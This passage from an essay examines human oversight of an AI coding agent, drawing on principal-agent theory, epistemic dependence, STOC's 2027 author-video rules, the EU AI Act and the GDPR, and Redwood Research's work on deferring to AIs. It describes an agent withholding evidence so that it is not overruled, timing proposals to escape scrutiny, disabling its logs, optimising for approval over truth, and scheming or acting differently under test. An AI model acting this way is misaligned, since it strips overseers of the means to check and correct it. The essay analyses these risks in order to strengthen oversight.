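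The superior gains something from this, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled less often works harder to find good projects. Let B be 100 and α be 0.7, and suppose the superior cuts her own chance of being informed from 50% to 20%. If the subordinate's chance stays at 50%, her payoff before the cost of becoming informed falls from 67.5 to 48. If the subordinate responds by raising it to 80%, she gets 64.8, almost as much as before, and does much less work. In this model, a firm even does best by giving its managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because an overloaded manager can credibly promise not to interfere.

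The engineer should be cautious about expecting the same benefit from an AI agent, because its effort depends mainly on its training and computing budget, not on whether it feels discouraged. The effect could partly carry over, since an agent trained on her approvals might stop proposing things she tends to reject. But Aghion and Tirole point out that when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking simply improves behaviour. The engineer therefore gains no useful initiative from the agent by relaxing her checks on whether it has switched off its logs.

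Blind approval is also reasonable only if the average proposal does more good than harm. Suppose a proposal brings a benefit of 10 but might instead cause a loss of 200. Blind approval then has a positive expected value only if the chance of the loss is below about 4.8%. Above that, the engineer should refuse every such proposal until the agent gives her evidence that rules out the loss.

Her formal authority is then useful even though she is uninformed. In a variant of the model, one project would harm the superior, so she approves the subordinate's choice only after seeing evidence that it is not that project. The evidence must be *hard information*, which she can verify once she sees it. A machine-checked proof that an edit cannot reach the backups would be hard information. The agent's assurance that the edit is safe is *soft information*, which she can only believe or disbelieve.

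The agent may prefer not to provide such evidence. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ too much from the superior's does better to withhold information that would help her investigate, because an informed superior might overrule it. The company, not the agent, should therefore decide what the agent has to disclose.

Urgency also shifts real authority to the agent, because a superior with little time approves after a quick look. An agent whose project would not suit her could gain by submitting it late, so a late proposal may deserve more scrutiny. The number of times she overrules the agent is a poor measure of her control, because the agent may already avoid proposing what she would reject. Aghion and Tirole suggest also examining whom the decisions benefit. If most of the changes the engineer approved made the agent's work easier and few helped customers, the agent has probably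 been making the decisions.

### When is it reasonable to rely on what one cannot check?

An uninformed superior can still sensibly approve a proposal if she has good reason to trust it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that people can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to think that someone else does. Hardwig, for example, believes that relativity is correct but lacks the mathematics to read the articles that support it.

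Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group then spent about 60 more analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. If it were irrational to rely on colleagues in this way, much of modern science would be irrational too.

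Reliance can fail, however, when nobody in the chain of trust has the evidence. Suppose the engineer approves the new weights because the proxy rates them at 98%, and the proxy does so because she approved the last five sets. She approved those because the proxy had rated them highly too. The chain is then circular, and nobody in it has examined any weights. If the agent has run thorough experiments on the new model, the chain ends in some evidence, but the engineer still has to decide whether to trust the agent's account of it.

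That requires a way to recognise an expert. A patient can ask several doctors which cardiologist is best. The engineer can ask other AI systems about the agent, but they may share its mistakes. She can also look at the agent's record on work that people could check, although that record is weaker evidence about very different work. Hardwig accepts that rational deference is impossible where people can't identify the experts at all.

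A layperson may also refuse to defer because they suspect the expert of lying, protecting colleagues or having an interest in the outcome. Hardwig observes that such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument directly. If a coding agent's training rewarded approvals, it may have favoured claims that win approval over claims that are true. The engineer has good grounds to discount the agent's claims about its own proposals.

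If she has no such grounds, Hardwig thinks she should let the expert judge whether her objections are sound, even when they still seem good to her. This applies to questions that evidence can answer. But whether to accept a small risk of losing customers' data for a faster agent depends partly on what the company values, so the agent's expertise does not settle it. She can also believe the agent and still refuse to give it power that she could not take back.

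### A conference that asks authors to explain

Mathematicians and computer scientists now have a similar problem with research papers. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, changed its rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that such authors would probably be unable to answer basic questions about their results.

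STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every author to be human and makes each one responsible for the submission. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each author may appear on at most five. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the committee expects reviewers to evaluate the work themselves and use language models only to support their judgement.

Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author appears on screen and explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help prepare the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

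The video mainly tests whether a person is informed and can answer for the work. It doesn't show that the work is correct, since an author can clearly explain a proof that contains a mistake, and a machine-checked proof can be correct even if nobody can explain it. But watching the videos would take far less time than checking the proofs. STOC's public list of submissions shows 1,665 papers, so watching every video would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if they split the work evenly.

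The limit of five papers was meant to keep the number of submissions manageable. After about 800 in each of the two previous years, the committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, and possibly many more without new rules. The total exceeded that range, although it might have been higher still without the limit. An author could also rehearse a script written by AI, and the instructions don't provide for live questions. The committee calls the rules experiments, and reviewers have not yet finished the first round.

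The engineer's company could adopt a similar rule for the 50 changes a month that affect permissions, backups or logging. A person would have to present each change to a colleague and answer questions. At ten minutes per change, this would take just over eight hours a month, plus preparation. If nobody could explain a change, the company would at least know that it was relying on the agent, though the change might still be good.

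### What the law requires

Some laws require human oversight. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires it for *high-risk* AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. A coding agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but it might maintain software that does.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Oversight measures should match the system's risks and autonomy.

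These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Union's stated reasons were missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

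An approval proxy could not replace the people Article 14 requires, because the article refers to "natural persons", meaning human beings. But the article doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. A company could probably let a proxy decide routine cases if trained people monitored it and could override and stop it. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A proxy trained on both people's decisions would not meet this requirement.

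Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. A reviewer may know that she tends to over-rely on the proxy and still have only ten minutes to review each change.

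Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about individuals that rely *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by adding a person who merely approves the results. For human involvement to be meaningful, the person must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam applied this idea to Uber and found that human involvement in decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts had been little more than symbolic.

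The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank made the formal decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered real as well as formal authority.

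By the same reasoning, if a proxy predicts that a loan officer would refuse an application, and the officer nearly always follows the prediction, the prediction may legally count as the decision. Training the proxy on her past decisions doesn't involve her in the new one. The GDPR allows fully automated decisions in some cases, for example with the applicant's explicit consent, so a company might lawfully use the proxy. But it would have to treat the decision as automated and provide the required safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene. The 2026 changes to the AI Act don't affect the GDPR.

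### Hold back, hand over, or doubt the final say

The law leaves open what a company should do when a careful, competent and fully authorised person still can't judge a proposal.

One answer is not to make changes that nobody can verify. If the engineer cannot recognise any of the flaws, the company is in effect installing unreviewed changes. Waiting usually slows the company down, but it can make up the lost time later. A bad change to the agent, its logs or the gate can damage the means of finding and correcting mistakes. The company could restrict only changes of this kind, and let the agent work freely on software that people can easily test and restore. New model weights would have to wait until people had a better way to examine them.

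A company that follows the restriction and waits may fall behind one that doesn't. Small steps can also add up to something nobody would have approved, so people would have to check the combined result as well as each step.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that avoiding deferring to AI systems will become increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible. Its essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers how people could hand over judgement deliberately. The essay defines full deference as letting AI systems do almost all the work of developing their successors, managing the risks from AI and making strategic decisions. The systems would still have to accept correction from people, who would keep control over long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the world.

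The essay recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, since less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to *scheme*, or secretly work against the people who use them. The systems would also need good judgement on problems where nobody can check the answer and feedback is poor or absent. People could begin with partial deference, for example by handing over safety research while still making the strategic choices.

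The first systems could be imperfect as long as they were trustworthy and wise enough to make their successors more so. The essay calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". In the earlier example of successive proxies, repairs at each step could at best limit the loss of agreement with the engineer, whereas the essay's hope is that each generation will improve on the last.

A deliberate handover has clear advantages over the gradual one described earlier, because somebody chooses when it happens, which tasks it covers and what tests the system has to pass first. Redwood Research informally estimates that, with a good start, the AI systems would have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks successfully, even if they were only about a month ahead of rivals and other dangers. Its essay mostly assumes that other work has already ruled out scheming and that the systems don't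 behave differently because they recognise a test, though these possibilities are among the main reasons to doubt a test of trustworthiness. Redwood also describes deferring to AI systems in a hurry as hugely risky, would much prefer more time, and admits that the basin might not exist or might be very hard to reach.

Both of these positions give some weight to a human decision, either about each change or about the handover. A more sceptical view is that a human final say protects people much less than they expect, even if the AI never lies. Suppose the company trains its agent on human approval, or picks the most popular of thousands of plans. The winning plan may persuade people using only true statements in a well-chosen order, even if the agent doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. An honest adviser who optimised for King Midas's approval would have given him the golden touch, because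 he sincerely wanted it.

Plans that leave later decisions to a procedure are especially hard to judge. The engineer might approve a plan to "learn what customers want, then redesign the agent accordingly". Each redesign could change how the agent interprets customers' wishes, and after 50 rounds the agent might be pursuing a goal she would have rejected at the start.

Even when informed people honestly approve a plan, others may have grounds to call it bad. People's values also show in what they do, what they later regret and what they conclude after reflection, and approval on one afternoon can conflict with all of these. It might help a great deal to ask an honest AI which of its proposals people would come to regret. But to answer well, the AI would have to know which omissions and consequences matter to people, and the company had hoped human approval would supply much of that knowledge.

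The sceptical argument is a reason to examine how the agent chose the proposals it sent to the engineer. Her approval is at least independent of the selection if the agent picked the new weights from 1,000 candidates because they did best in tests of real work, but not if it picked them because she was most likely to approve them. The argument isn't a reason to remove her power to refuse or stop a change, since she can still block a plan that alarms her.
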